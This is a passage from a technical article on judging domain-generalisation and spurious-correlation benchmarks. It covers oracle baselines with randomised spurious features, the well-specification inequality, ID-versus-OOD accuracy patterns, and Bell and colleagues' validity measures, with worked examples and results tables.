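Shuffling leaves g unchanged but makes the background independent of the animal. A model that answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand is wrong about cows on sand and camels on grass, so its error is

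s(1 − g) + (1 − s)g

In the first environment, p = 0.95 and s = 0.3, so g = 0.32 and the error is 0.3 × 0.68 + 0.7 × 0.32 = 0.43. The same calculation gives 0.50 in the second environment and 0.42 in the third. On the small-margin problem, the two classes are equally common, so a model that uses only the shuffled features has an error of 0.50 in every environment.

The next table compares these values with the errors that Aubin and colleagues measured. Each cell lists the three environments in order.

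| Method | Cows and camels | Cows and camels, scrambled | Small margin | Small margin, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious features only (calculated) | 0.43, 0.50, 0.42 | 0.43, 0.50, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| ERM | 0.40, 0.47, 0.40 | 0.43, 0.50, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.47 | 0.48, 0.49, 0.47 |
| IRMv1 | 0.43, 0.50, 0.42 | 0.43, 0.50, 0.42 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.48 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.48 |
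| ANDMask | 0.42, 0.49, 0.42 | 0.43, 0.50, 0.42 | 0.35, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.45, 0.49, 0.46 |
| IGA | 0.43, 0.50, 0.42 | 0.43, 0.50, 0.42 | 0.47, 0.48, 0.46 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.47 |
| Oracle baseline | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

On cows and camels, 19 of the 24 errors for the four methods equal the calculated value to two decimal places, and the other five are within 0.03 of it. This is strong evidence that the models classified the background. A model that always answered "camel" would have errors of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, and one that guessed at random would have an error of 0.50 everywhere.

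Gap closed would not have shown this. On the plain version, ERM moved only 5% to 7% of the way from the pure-shortcut error to the oracle's, yet IRMv1's gap closed, between −5% and −8%, suggests a method slightly worse than a reasonable baseline.

The identification depends on the first and third environments, because in the second, cows and camels are equally common, so following the background, guessing at random and giving a constant answer all produce an error of 0.50. The small-margin problem has this weakness in every environment. Benchmark designers who use a shuffled test split can avoid the weakness by making one class more common than the other in some environments.

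When a calculation isn't possible, one can train the reference model by reversing the oracle procedure. This means shuffling the invariant features in the training and validation data, leaving the spurious ones unchanged, and testing on the usual split. In regression, such a model can do worse than one that ignores its input, because its predictions still depend on the spurious features, which are shuffled in the test data. In the version of the regression problem with one cause, one effect and σₑ² = 1, the test error is 1 for the best prediction from the cause, 2 for always predicting the mean, and 3.3 for the model that uses only the effect.

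### Whether the training data allow a method to reach the oracle

The oracle benefits from the experimenter's knowledge of which features are spurious. Other methods have to work this out from the training data, which may not contain enough information. A large gap between the oracle and the other methods can therefore mean that those methods are poor or that the task is impossible as posed.

On cows and camels, the failures were due to the methods. Ahuja and colleagues proposed IB-ERM, which adds to ERM a penalty on the variance of the model's output. It follows the information bottleneck principle of keeping only as much information about the input as the prediction requires. Here the animal completely determines the label, so the background is redundant, and the output of a model that uses both varies more than necessary. With three training environments, IB-ERM matched the oracle's error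 of 0.00 on both versions of the problem. Wang and colleagues also matched the oracle with few environments, using subspace recovery.

On the small-margin problem with three environments, Ahuja and colleagues measured errors of 0.48 or 0.49 for all four of their methods and 0.01 for the oracle. This result is weak evidence about the methods, because three environments are too few for five spurious dimensions. With six environments, IRM's error fell to 0.14 and ERM's to 0.33. A benchmark should therefore include either a method that matches the oracle's error or an argument that the training data are sufficient.

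Ahuja and colleagues also describe IB-ERM as close to the oracle on datasets in which the invariant features fully determine the label, and they include two photograph datasets in this group. But their table of image results has no oracle column. On one of these datasets, a version of COCO, IB-ERM raised accuracy from 22.7% to 31.7%. Without an oracle result for comparison, readers cannot tell whether that is most of the possible improvement or a small part of it.

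### Oracles trained on the test environment

Some researchers use "oracle" for a model trained on labelled data from the test environment. Unlike the baseline trained on randomised spurious features, this model shows how well a model could do if it had seen the new environment. *Oracle model selection* is a third use of the word, and means choosing an ordinary model's hyperparameters using test-environment data.

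Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared eight methods with two oracles, one trained only on data from the test environment and the other on pooled data from all environments. One task was to predict which intensive-care patients in the eICU database would die in hospital. They trained on hospitals in the Midwest, West and Northeast of the United States and tested on the South, whose patients had the most distinctive demographics. For another task, they trained on two American collections of chest X-rays and tested on PadChest, the only collection from outside the United States.

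The table shows AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The hyperparameters come from validation on the training environments.

| Task | ERM | Oracle, test environment only | Oracle, all environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care | 0.879 | 0.852 | 0.878 |
| Pneumonia on X-rays | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.812 |
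| Eight X-ray labels | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| Deaths, with an added shortcut | 0.305 | 0.963 | 0.767 |

On the intensive-care data, ERM did at least as well as either oracle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the South is probably not out-of-distribution, and that it would be unfair to judge OOD generalisation methods on this task. Strengthening the invariance penalties only made performance worse. The oracle trained on the South alone scored below ERM, perhaps because it had fewer patients to learn from.

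The X-ray results do show a gap, but it could come from correlation shift or diversity shift. The absence of a gap doesn't rule out a shortcut either. If the same spurious correlation holds in the training and test environments, ERM and the oracle can both rely on it and score equally well.

The last row shows why a test-trained oracle can't replace one trained with randomised features. Zhang and colleagues added a copy of the outcome to each patient's record and flipped it with probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in the training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. ERM's 0.879 on the original records is the best available estimate of performance without the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues point out that the oracle trained on the South scored well above that because it learned the reversed shortcut. The oracle trained on all environments scored well below it, presumably because its data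 mixed both directions of the correlation. The added column alone would have an AUROC of 0.10 on the same test data, so ERM's 0.305 shows that it relied heavily but not entirely on that column.

These results also show when the percentage of the gap closed becomes meaningless. On the original intensive-care data, the oracle trained on all environments scores 0.001 below ERM and VREx scores 0.006 below, so the formula gives 600% of the gap closed for VREx. With flip probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in training, the added column is nearly useless, and ERM scores 0.865 against the shortcut-free 0.879. CORAL's 0.872 would close half the gap, although the improvement is smaller than the standard deviation of either score. When ERM and the oracle differ by no more than the noise, one should report that the benchmark has no measurable gap and omit the percentage.

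### How the gap changes with the sample size

The oracle learns from a finite sample, so its error depends on how much data it has. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measured this dependence on a version of Colored MNIST. Their oracle was a model given greyscale images. The Adv-Color method receives the coloured images but explicitly suppresses colour information.

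| Training images | Greyscale oracle | Adv-Color | IRM | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.0% | 74.5% | 72.0% | 69.0% |
| 2,000 | 93.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 90.0% |

With four times as many images, the gap between ERM and the oracle shrank from 13 points to 3. The share of the gap that IRM closed changed much less, from 23% to 33%, and the 33% is based on a one-point difference over five runs. Most of the improvement came from more data, regardless of method.

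More data would not have this effect on the original Colored MNIST, where following colour is the most accurate rule in the training environments. A model that ignores colour cannot reach 93% accuracy on that dataset, because shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time. Zhou and colleagues' version must therefore have less label noise. Shape is probably the better predictor in it, so that ERM learns to use shape once it has enough examples.

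Zhou and colleagues warn against reading too much into the comparison, because the oracle receives a different input from the other models. Its greyscale images remove colour instead of randomising it, so the oracle does not have to learn that colour is irrelevant. An oracle trained on randomly coloured digits would be a fairer comparison, and Adv-Color partly serves as one. It beat IRM by 2.5 points with 500 images and by 0.5 points with 2,000, but it has the advantage of targeting colour directly, whereas IRM has to find out which feature is spurious.

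More images did not make up for training environments that were too similar. Zhou and colleagues also varied a diversity parameter, set to 0.4 in the table above, which is based on how much the colour-flip probabilities differ between the training environments. With 2,000 images, ERM scored 82.0% at a diversity of 0, 90.0% at 0.4 and 92.0% at 0.8, and IRM scored 83.5%, 91.0% and 94.5% at the same settings.

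IRM's last score is higher than the greyscale oracle's 93.0%. The oracle's score is reported only at 0.4, but a model with no colour input should score about the same at every level. A score above the oracle's is worth investigating, because the method may be using the spurious feature in a way that happens to help in the test environment, or the oracle may need better tuning.

### Features that are hard to randomise

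To build an oracle, you have to know the spurious feature and be able to change it without changing anything else. Both are easy in a linear problem, where the spurious features are five numbers in a list, but harder with real data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, left the added-column experiments out of their X-ray study because such changes to an image would have no clinical meaning.

Even in a table, shuffling one column may not remove the spurious feature. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues selected patients so that death was much more common among men in the training regions and among women in the South. ERM had an AUROC of 0.652 when the records included gender and 0.766 when they didn't, still far below the 0.886 of the oracle trained on the South. Body weight and other measurements presumably still indicated gender. An oracle trained with a shuffled gender column could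 also infer gender from these measurements, so it would underestimate what a model can achieve without the shortcut.

One alternative is to drop examples until the correlation disappears. If 20% of the men and 10% of the women in a dataset died, removing five in nine of the men who died would bring both rates to 10%. This keeps every remaining record realistic and also deals with indirect indicators of gender, but it can discard most of the data. Balancing the four groups of Waterbirds would leave 56 images of each, or 224 out of 4,795. The oracle would then do worse because it had less to learn from, so ERM should be compared using a training set of the same size.

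Image generators can also randomise spurious features. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, for example, describes a pipeline in which one model locates the animal or object, a second traces its outline, and a third generates four new backgrounds for each training image.

 

The pipeline in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* leaves the validation and test images unchanged, which suits a training method. An oracle baseline would require editing those images too. Editing can also leave traces that a model could learn to rely on. For example, a duck moved to a forest background may keep a rim of water around its feet. To check for such effects, one can replace each background with another of the same kind, such as one lake with another. If an ordinary model's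 accuracy drops on these images, the editing is responsible.

An oracle is also limited by the list of spurious features used to build it. If someone removes the hospital's metal token from X-rays but image contrast still differs between hospitals, the oracle can learn to use the contrast. Its score then estimates the performance attainable without the token, which may be higher or lower than the performance attainable without any shortcut.

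### When a spurious feature is worth using

Using the oracle baseline as a target assumes that a model should ignore the spurious feature. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, argue that this can be a mistake when some causes of the outcome are missing from the data, because a spurious feature may stand in for a missing cause. For example, a laboratory measurement can reflect a physiological state that nobody observes directly, and it remains useful as long as laboratories take it in the same way.

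Their example has an observed cause c, an unobserved cause u and a proxy x:

y = c + u + noise

x = u − c + noise

Both causes and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Without x, the best prediction is ŷ = c. With x, it is ŷ = (3c + x)/2, because x + c is a noisy measurement of u. An oracle trained on shuffled values of x would learn the first rule, and ERM would learn the second. If both models train on undisturbed data, they have the following mean squared errors in various test environments.

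| Test environment | Oracle (c only) | ERM (c and x) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| x shuffled | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| u higher by 2 on average | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| x higher by 2, u unchanged | 2.0 | 2.5 |

ERM does better than the oracle when nothing changes, and much better when the unobserved cause shifts, because x reflects part of the shift. It does worse than the oracle when something disturbs x itself. Adding random noise to x also makes ERM do worse than the oracle once the noise variance exceeds 2.

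The oracle's error is the lowest attainable without the spurious feature, but the objection is correct that it is not the lowest attainable in every environment. It is the relevant standard when the feature carries no information or when nobody can tell whether it does. A benchmark that shuffles x measures how much relying on x increases error if the correlation no longer holds. Whether to rely on x depends on how likely that is, so it helps to also report the errors of ERM and the oracle in an environment where the correlation holds.

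Zuo and Wang propose deciding separately for each environment whether to rely on a proxy. Their method learns from the training environments which signs indicate that a proxy is still reliable, then checks for them in unlabelled data from the new environment. In the example, extra noise in x increases its variance, which can be measured without labels. The method predicted better than fixed choices of features in simulations and two applications, although the gain was small in the one using census income data. On a benchmark, a method of this kind should come close to ERM where the correlation holds and to the oracle where it is broken.

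However, unlabelled data can't always show whether to use x. The last two rows of the table have the same distribution of c and x, since x is higher by 2 on average and nothing else about the inputs changes. Using x reduces the error from 6.0 to 2.5 in one case and raises it from 2.0 to 2.5 in the other. Zuo and Wang show that no summary of the inputs is enough to decide in such cases, so deciding requires either some labels from the new environment or outside knowledge of what has changed.

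## Checking that the benchmark detects reliance on the spurious feature

A benchmark can change a spurious feature's correlation with the label in the test environment and still give the highest scores to models that rely on that feature. Suppose Colored MNIST kept its training environments, where colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on average, but had a test environment with 78% agreement instead of 10%. A model that uses only colour would then score 78% and one that uses only shape would score 75%, so a method that had learned to ignore colour would look worse than ERM.

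### The inequality that the test environment has to satisfy

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, call benchmarks with this defect misspecified. A *well-specified* benchmark satisfies

acc_test(f_inv) > acc_test(f_all)

Here f_all is the most accurate model on the training distribution when every feature is available, f_inv is the most accurate one that uses only invariant features, and acc_test is accuracy in the test environment. The original Colored MNIST easily satisfies the inequality, since acc_test is 75% for f_inv and 10% for f_all.

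According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), an earlier workshop paper, a test environment is suitable if the spurious correlation reverses or its signal-to-noise ratio falls far enough. A small example shows how far that is. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and give the model two numbers:

x_inv ~ N(y, 1)

x_spu ~ N(m·y, v)

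In training, m = 1 and v = 1, so the two numbers are equally informative and the best rule is to add them and predict the sign of the sum. In any environment, this rule's accuracy is Φ((1 + m)/√(1 + v)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The rule that uses only x_inv scores Φ(1), or 84.1%, in every environment.

| Test environment | m | v | Both numbers | x_inv only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
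| Same as training | 1 | 1 | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Slightly weaker correlation | 0.7 | 1 | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Much weaker correlation | 0.2 | 1 | 80.2% | 84.1% |
| Same signal, more noise | 1 | 8 | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| No correlation | 0 | 1 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Reversed correlation | −1 | 1 | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The benchmark is well-specified once m drops below 0.41 or v rises above 3. When neither condition holds, accuracy is lower than in training, but the spurious feature is still worth using.

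The training environments matter too. Salaudeen and Koyejo tried adding a training environment with 20% colour agreement. Following shape is then the best rule for the pooled training data, so both sides of the inequality are 75%, even though the test environment has not changed.

If the builder can randomise the spurious feature, they can easily check the inequality by scoring ERM and the oracle baseline in the benchmark's own test environment. Trained models are a better guide here than ideal ones. On Waterbirds, the bird fully determines the label, so an ideal model with access to every feature would gain nothing from using the background, and the two sides of the inequality would be equal. Real networks trained on the 4,795 images do use the background, and the benchmark is supposed to detect this reliance.

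### Why accuracy on the line is a warning sign

Backgrounds in natural photographs are harder to randomise, so Salaudeen and colleagues use indirect evidence, the relation between ID and OOD accuracy across many models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) found that models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy on variants of the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, camera-trap pictures and a synthetic pose-estimation task. If each model is plotted as a point, with OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, the points lie close to a straight line once each accuracy is converted to a probit, the number z for which Φ(z) equals the accuracy. The paper also reported weaker correlations, for instance on some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides.

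Salaudeen and colleagues conclude from this that these datasets don't test for harmful shortcuts, though many researchers took it as evidence that shortcuts rarely do much harm in practice. The two-number example illustrates their reasoning. Suppose models predict the sign of x_inv + b·x_spu, with b between 0 and 1. As b rises from 0 to 1, ID accuracy rises from 84.1% to 92.1%. If m is 0.7 at test time, OOD accuracy also rises, from 84.1% to 88.5%, apart from a slight dip at the end. If m is 0, OOD accuracy falls from 84.1% to 76.0%. So when the shortcut is harmful at test time, the models that rely on it most have the best ID accuracy and the worst OOD accuracy, and we should not see a strong positive correlation between the two.

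Salaudeen and colleagues found that most leading benchmarks show a positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that their audit covered datasets from DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled, and from WILDS, a collection of naturally occurring distribution shifts. If the datasets are misspecified, it is unsurprising that ERM often achieves the best OOD accuracy on them. The result also fits the measurements of Ye and colleagues, who placed PACS, OfficeHome and the camera-trap pictures under diversity shift. The audit did find that spurious correlations are a real concern in CivilComments, a text dataset of 2 million comments from news sites.

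Few natural datasets are well-specified. The ICLR 2026 version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. A pandemic can abruptly change who comes to a hospital and why, without changing what a given disease looks like on a scan.

Testing a model on scans from a new hospital may not reveal that it relies on a spurious feature. Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to detect a collapsed lung partly from the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. Scans from another hospital would be OOD, but if most of its patients with a collapsed lung already had a tube, the shortcut would work there too. To detect the shortcut, the test set needs to include patients with a collapsed lung who have not yet been treated.

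### Inverse patterns and the choice of models

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier studies missed inverse correlations because their sample of models was biased. Their main evidence comes from Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset that tests whether models trained on slides from a few hospitals work on slides from others.

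The researchers took ten versions of one network that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for between one and ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers. They also trained 24,000 more in sets of 24, with an added loss that pushed the members of each set to respond to different features.

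Among classifiers built on the same pretrained network, longer training usually raised ID accuracy a little and lowered OOD accuracy. The diverse classifiers covered a much wider range and made it obvious that OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together, the decline disappeared. The models formed a vertical line because they had similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy.

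They found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, with worst-group accuracy on the vertical axis, and a set of paper abstracts in which the test data came from a different period. They distinguish five patterns, and the last column of the table gives the consequence of each for a benchmark meant to detect shortcuts.

| OOD accuracy plotted against ID accuracy | Explanation by Teney and colleagues | Consequence for the benchmark |
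|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift | No sign that the shortcut costs accuracy |
| Vertical line | Several features give the same ID accuracy | The shortcut may matter, but other evidence has to show it |
| Low horizontal line | Shift too severe for any model | Scores cannot separate the methods |
| No clear trend | As for the vertical line, with a wider range of ID accuracy | Accuracy on each group may show the cause |
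| Falling line | A feature helps ID and misleads OOD | Reliance on some feature costs accuracy |

Papers use conflicting terms for the falling line. Teney and colleagues call it "misspecification" because the training objective is at odds with the goal of OOD accuracy. As Salaudeen and colleagues use the term, however, a benchmark with a falling line is a candidate for being "well-specified".

A negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy can also depend on wrong training labels. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Colored MNIST until they fitted every training label, then tested them on images with clean labels and a weaker colour correlation. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when the training labels had little noise, but the correlation became negative at higher noise levels.

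They repeated the experiment on satellite images, after linking the label to the geographic region and adding label noise with a probability of 0.5. They trained more than 400 models. The correlation was negative among models that fitted all the noisy labels and positive among models trained without label noise. It was also positive, but weaker, among models that were trained on the noisy labels but didn't fit them all because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or narrower layers.

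Sanyal and colleagues explain this by what a model needs in order to memorise a wrong label. The relevant features point to the right label, so the model has to give weight to irrelevant ones. For a linear classifier that uses k irrelevant features, they prove that a shift in those features turns a positive prediction into a negative one with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k · (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

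The weights on the irrelevant features have magnitudes between τ and M, γ measures how directly the average shift opposes these weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the largest score the classifier gives to any input. The bound applies when C is at most τγk. With τ, M and σ equal to 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 5, the probability is at least 46% for k = 20 irrelevant features and 94% for k = 40. More data may lower OOD accuracy, because at a constant noise rate a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In linear simulations with label noise, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

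So a falling line does not prove that the intended shortcut caused it. In these experiments, a spurious correlation without label noise did not produce a falling line, even though the models could have used the correlation. A benchmark builder who finds a falling line should repeat the plot with models that have not memorised the training labels, and with clean labels if possible.

### Whether a straight line proves misspecification

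A benchmark can be well-specified even if the models' ID and OOD accuracies lie on a straight line. In the two-number example with m = 0, the benchmark is well-specified because a model that uses only the non-spurious number has an OOD accuracy of 84.1%, against 76.0% for one that adds both numbers. Suppose every model adds the two numbers, but some do it less precisely, perhaps because they had less training data. If the imprecision acts like random noise with variance t, ID accuracy is Φ(2/√(2 + t)) and OOD accuracy is Φ(1/√(2 + t)). On the probit scale, OOD accuracy is exactly half of ID accuracy for every value of t, so the models lie on a straight line.

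All of these models rely on the shortcut to the same degree, so comparing them with each other cannot show how much it lowers OOD accuracy. Adding a single model that ignores x_spu would show the effect, since that model scores 84.1% in both environments, whereas a model on the line with the same ID accuracy scores 69.1% OOD.

A straight line is weak evidence against a benchmark if the models in the plot are all ERM networks of various sizes. It is much stronger evidence if the plot also includes models that should depend less on the suspected feature, for instance because their training data balanced the groups, and these models also gain nothing OOD. A positive correlation can also come from mixing different kinds of test example. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed this by finding subsets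 of standard test sets with the opposite trend.

It also matters which measure is plotted against in-distribution accuracy. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) tests AI agents on web tasks with normal charts and with misleading versions of them. It reports a correlation of −0.07 between accuracy on normal charts and retention, the share of tasks solved with normal charts that an agent still solves with misleading ones. This is good evidence that ability and robustness are separate properties, since even the agents with the highest retention lost about 40% of the tasks they had solved with normal charts. But it isn't an exception to accuracy on the line. If two agents solve 80% and 40% of the tasks with normal charts and each retains half, they would still solve 40% and 20% with misleading charts. Their retention would be the same, while accuracy with misleading charts would probably follow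 normal accuracy closely.

### Three requirements for a ranking

A benchmark also has to rank methods, and existing ones often rank them differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies on several datasets. The best method on Waterbirds was DFR, which retrains the last layer of a network on group-balanced data. On NICO++, a large collection of objects photographed in many contexts, DFR was second worst. Results on the two datasets were negatively correlated across methods. The standard deviation of the methods' scores was 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++, so the disagreement did not arise because Waterbirds had become too easy to separate the methods.

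Bell and colleagues propose three requirements. *ERM failure* means that an ERM model does much worse on some groups than on others, and they measure it by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups. *Discriminative power* means that different methods get different scores, which they measure by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across 22 methods. *Convergent validity* means that a benchmark agrees with similar benchmarks and disagrees with dissimilar ones.

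Applying the third requirement takes some measure of similarity. How often the spurious feature and the label occur together is not enough, because a model that receives greyscale images cannot exploit colour however strong the correlation is. Bell and colleagues instead measure how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task for a given type of model:

K = log [ P(Y_wg | X_wg, M_RW) / P(Y_wg | X_wg, M_ERM) ]

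X_wg and Y_wg are the inputs and labels of the worst test group. M_ERM is an ordinary model, and M_RW is the same model trained with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. K is high if reweighting makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable. The reported values are presumably averages per example, since totals over hundreds of images would be far larger. If so, and if the logarithm is natural, a K of 1.32 means that the reweighted model typically gives the correct label 3.7 times as much probability as the ordinary model does.

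Bell and colleagues checked K by altering existing datasets. K rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds. They also built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and Animals vs. Plants, whose groups are Asia and Europe. A linear classifier did no better than chance at identifying the continent from the Animals vs. Plants images, so models have no usable shortcut in that dataset.

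To score a benchmark's convergent validity, they correlated its results with those of every other benchmark and plotted each correlation against the difference in K between the two benchmarks. The score is the slope of the fitted line with its sign reversed, so a score of 0.41 means that the correlation falls by 0.41 for each additional unit of difference in K.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Convergent validity |
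|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
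| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet pictures selected for studying reliance on backgrounds, fails all three requirements. Accuracy is almost the same across its groups, so there is no real worst group to improve. Bell and colleagues judge that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants meet the first two requirements but not the third.

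The Animals vs. Plants result shows why ERM failure is not enough to establish that a benchmark detects reliance on the spurious feature. Accuracy differs between its groups although the models cannot use the continent, so some groups must be harder. The result also shows that small differences in K mean little, because K is slightly higher for Animals vs. Plants than for MetaShift, which Bell and colleagues treat as valid.

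NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so reweighting made the correct labels in its worst group less probable. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) designed the dataset to test generalisation across a large number of environments. It therefore measures something different from Waterbirds, and the difference between their results is no reason to distrust either dataset. Averaging the results would hide the fact that the two datasets measure different things.

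Researchers still rely on a handful of datasets. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares its method with eight others on Waterbirds, CelebA, skin-lesion images and two variants of MNIST. Waterbirds and CelebA meet all three requirements. However, Bell and colleagues think nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because it ties hair colour to a binary gender attribute assigned by outside annotators.

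### Whether agreement between benchmarks shows validity

Two benchmarks can rank methods similarly because they share a defect. If neither penalises reliance on a spurious feature, both will rank the methods with the best general accuracy highest. Agreement between them is informative only if there is separate evidence that at least one detects this reliance.

The convergent validity score also depends on which other benchmarks are in the comparison. Waterbirds and Citybirds have the highest scores, but Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with new backgrounds, so each one's line includes the other as a point with no difference in K and probably high agreement. Adding more copies would strengthen this effect without making either benchmark better.

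The scores for text are doubtful for another reason. K depends on the type of model, and Bell and colleagues note that values from their image network and their language model are not comparable. But the study has only two text datasets, so the slope for either one has to include comparisons with image datasets. MultiNLI's failure to meet this requirement is therefore weak evidence against it, although its K of −0.15 is a good reason not to use it to test for reliance on shortcuts.

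Bell and colleagues also tested whether K helps people choose a method. For each of eight datasets, they took the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K, and compared it with the methods that had the best average over all benchmarks and over valid benchmarks only. The method from the closest benchmark did best, or tied for best, on five of the eight datasets. Choosing by closest K gave a mean worst-group accuracy of 71.8% over the eight datasets, compared with 71.5% for choosing by the average over all benchmarks and 72.3% for choosing by the average over valid ones. Without MetaShift, choosing by closest K would be half a point ahead of choosing by the average over valid benchmarks. Overall, the results support dropping invalid benchmarks slightly more than matching on K, but both differences are small.

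### Checks to run before comparing methods

The most direct check comes first, and the later ones matter most where the builder cannot randomise the spurious feature.

1. Score ERM and the oracle baseline in the actual test environment. If the oracle is clearly ahead, relying on the shortcut costs accuracy. If they are level, the benchmark cannot reward a method for removing it. If ERM is ahead, the benchmark will penalise such a method.
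2. Compute ERM's accuracy on each group. Low accuracy where the spurious feature points to the wrong label suggests a shortcut. If the worst group is one where the feature points to the right label, that group is probably harder for some other reason.
3. Train models that differ in how much they use the feature, by varying the length of training, the regularisation and the balance of the groups. Plot OOD against ID accuracy separately for each pretrained network. A falling line supports the benchmark. If the line rises even for the models that use the feature least, the test environment probably doesn't penalise the shortcut.
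4. If the line falls, leave out the models that have memorised the training labels. If it now rises, label noise contributes to the pattern, and a method could improve its score by resisting memorisation without ignoring the shortcut.
5. Compute K with the type of model that the benchmark will test. A value near zero means that reweighting the groups does not help the worst one. The correlation may be harmless, or the groups may not match the feature that the model actually uses.
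6. Compare the spread across methods with the spread across repeated runs of one method. If the two are similar, the benchmark may still show that ERM fails, but its ranking of the methods is mostly noise.
7. Compare the ranking with one from a benchmark that passed the first check and has a similar K. Disagreement means that at least one ranking depends on something besides the shortcut, such as image quality or class balance, and a builder should find out what it is before publishing either.

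## Choosing hyperparameters without seeing the test environment

Most methods for avoiding shortcuts have a setting that controls how strongly they act, such as the penalty weight λ in IRMv1. On Colored MNIST, different values of λ can produce anything from a model that follows colour to one that largely ignores it. Researchers usually choose the value that gives the highest accuracy on held-out training data. This favours the shortcut, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in the held-out data too.

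Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* that, with IRM, VREx and CORAL, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) with high validation accuracy often did badly in the test environment. They think this is one of the main reasons many methods lose their advantage over ERM when tuning on test data is not allowed.

### Selection in the unit tests

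Aubin and colleagues also chose every method's hyperparameters, except the oracle baseline's, on validation data that still had the correlation. How much this affects their conclusions depends on the problem.

Selecting on validation error probably did little harm on cows and camels. A model that recognised the animal would make no validation errors, while one that followed the background would make a few. If any of the 20 trials had produced a model that used the animal, selection would have picked it.

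In the regression problem, using the effects of the target reduces the validation error, from 1 to 0.5 in the version with one cause, one effect and σₑ² = 1. IRMv1 and ANDMask closed between 69% and 96% of the gap to the oracle baseline despite the selection rule, and a better rule might have improved their results.

On the small-margin problem, the selection rule could have changed the outcome. A model that also uses the spurious features can classify the validation examples almost perfectly, whereas the best model that ignores them is wrong 1.3% of the time. Even if one trial had found the invariant features, a trial that relied on the spurious ones would probably have scored higher on validation. The poor scores on this problem may therefore be due to the hyperparameter search as well as the methods.

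With synthetic data, researchers can measure this effect by choosing each method's hyperparameters twice, once on correlated validation data and once on shuffled data. The second choice uses information that is normally unavailable, but the difference between the two test errors is the error added by selecting on correlated data. The gap to the oracle baseline doesn't isolate this added error, because the oracle uses shuffled data for both training and selection.

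### Three selection rules

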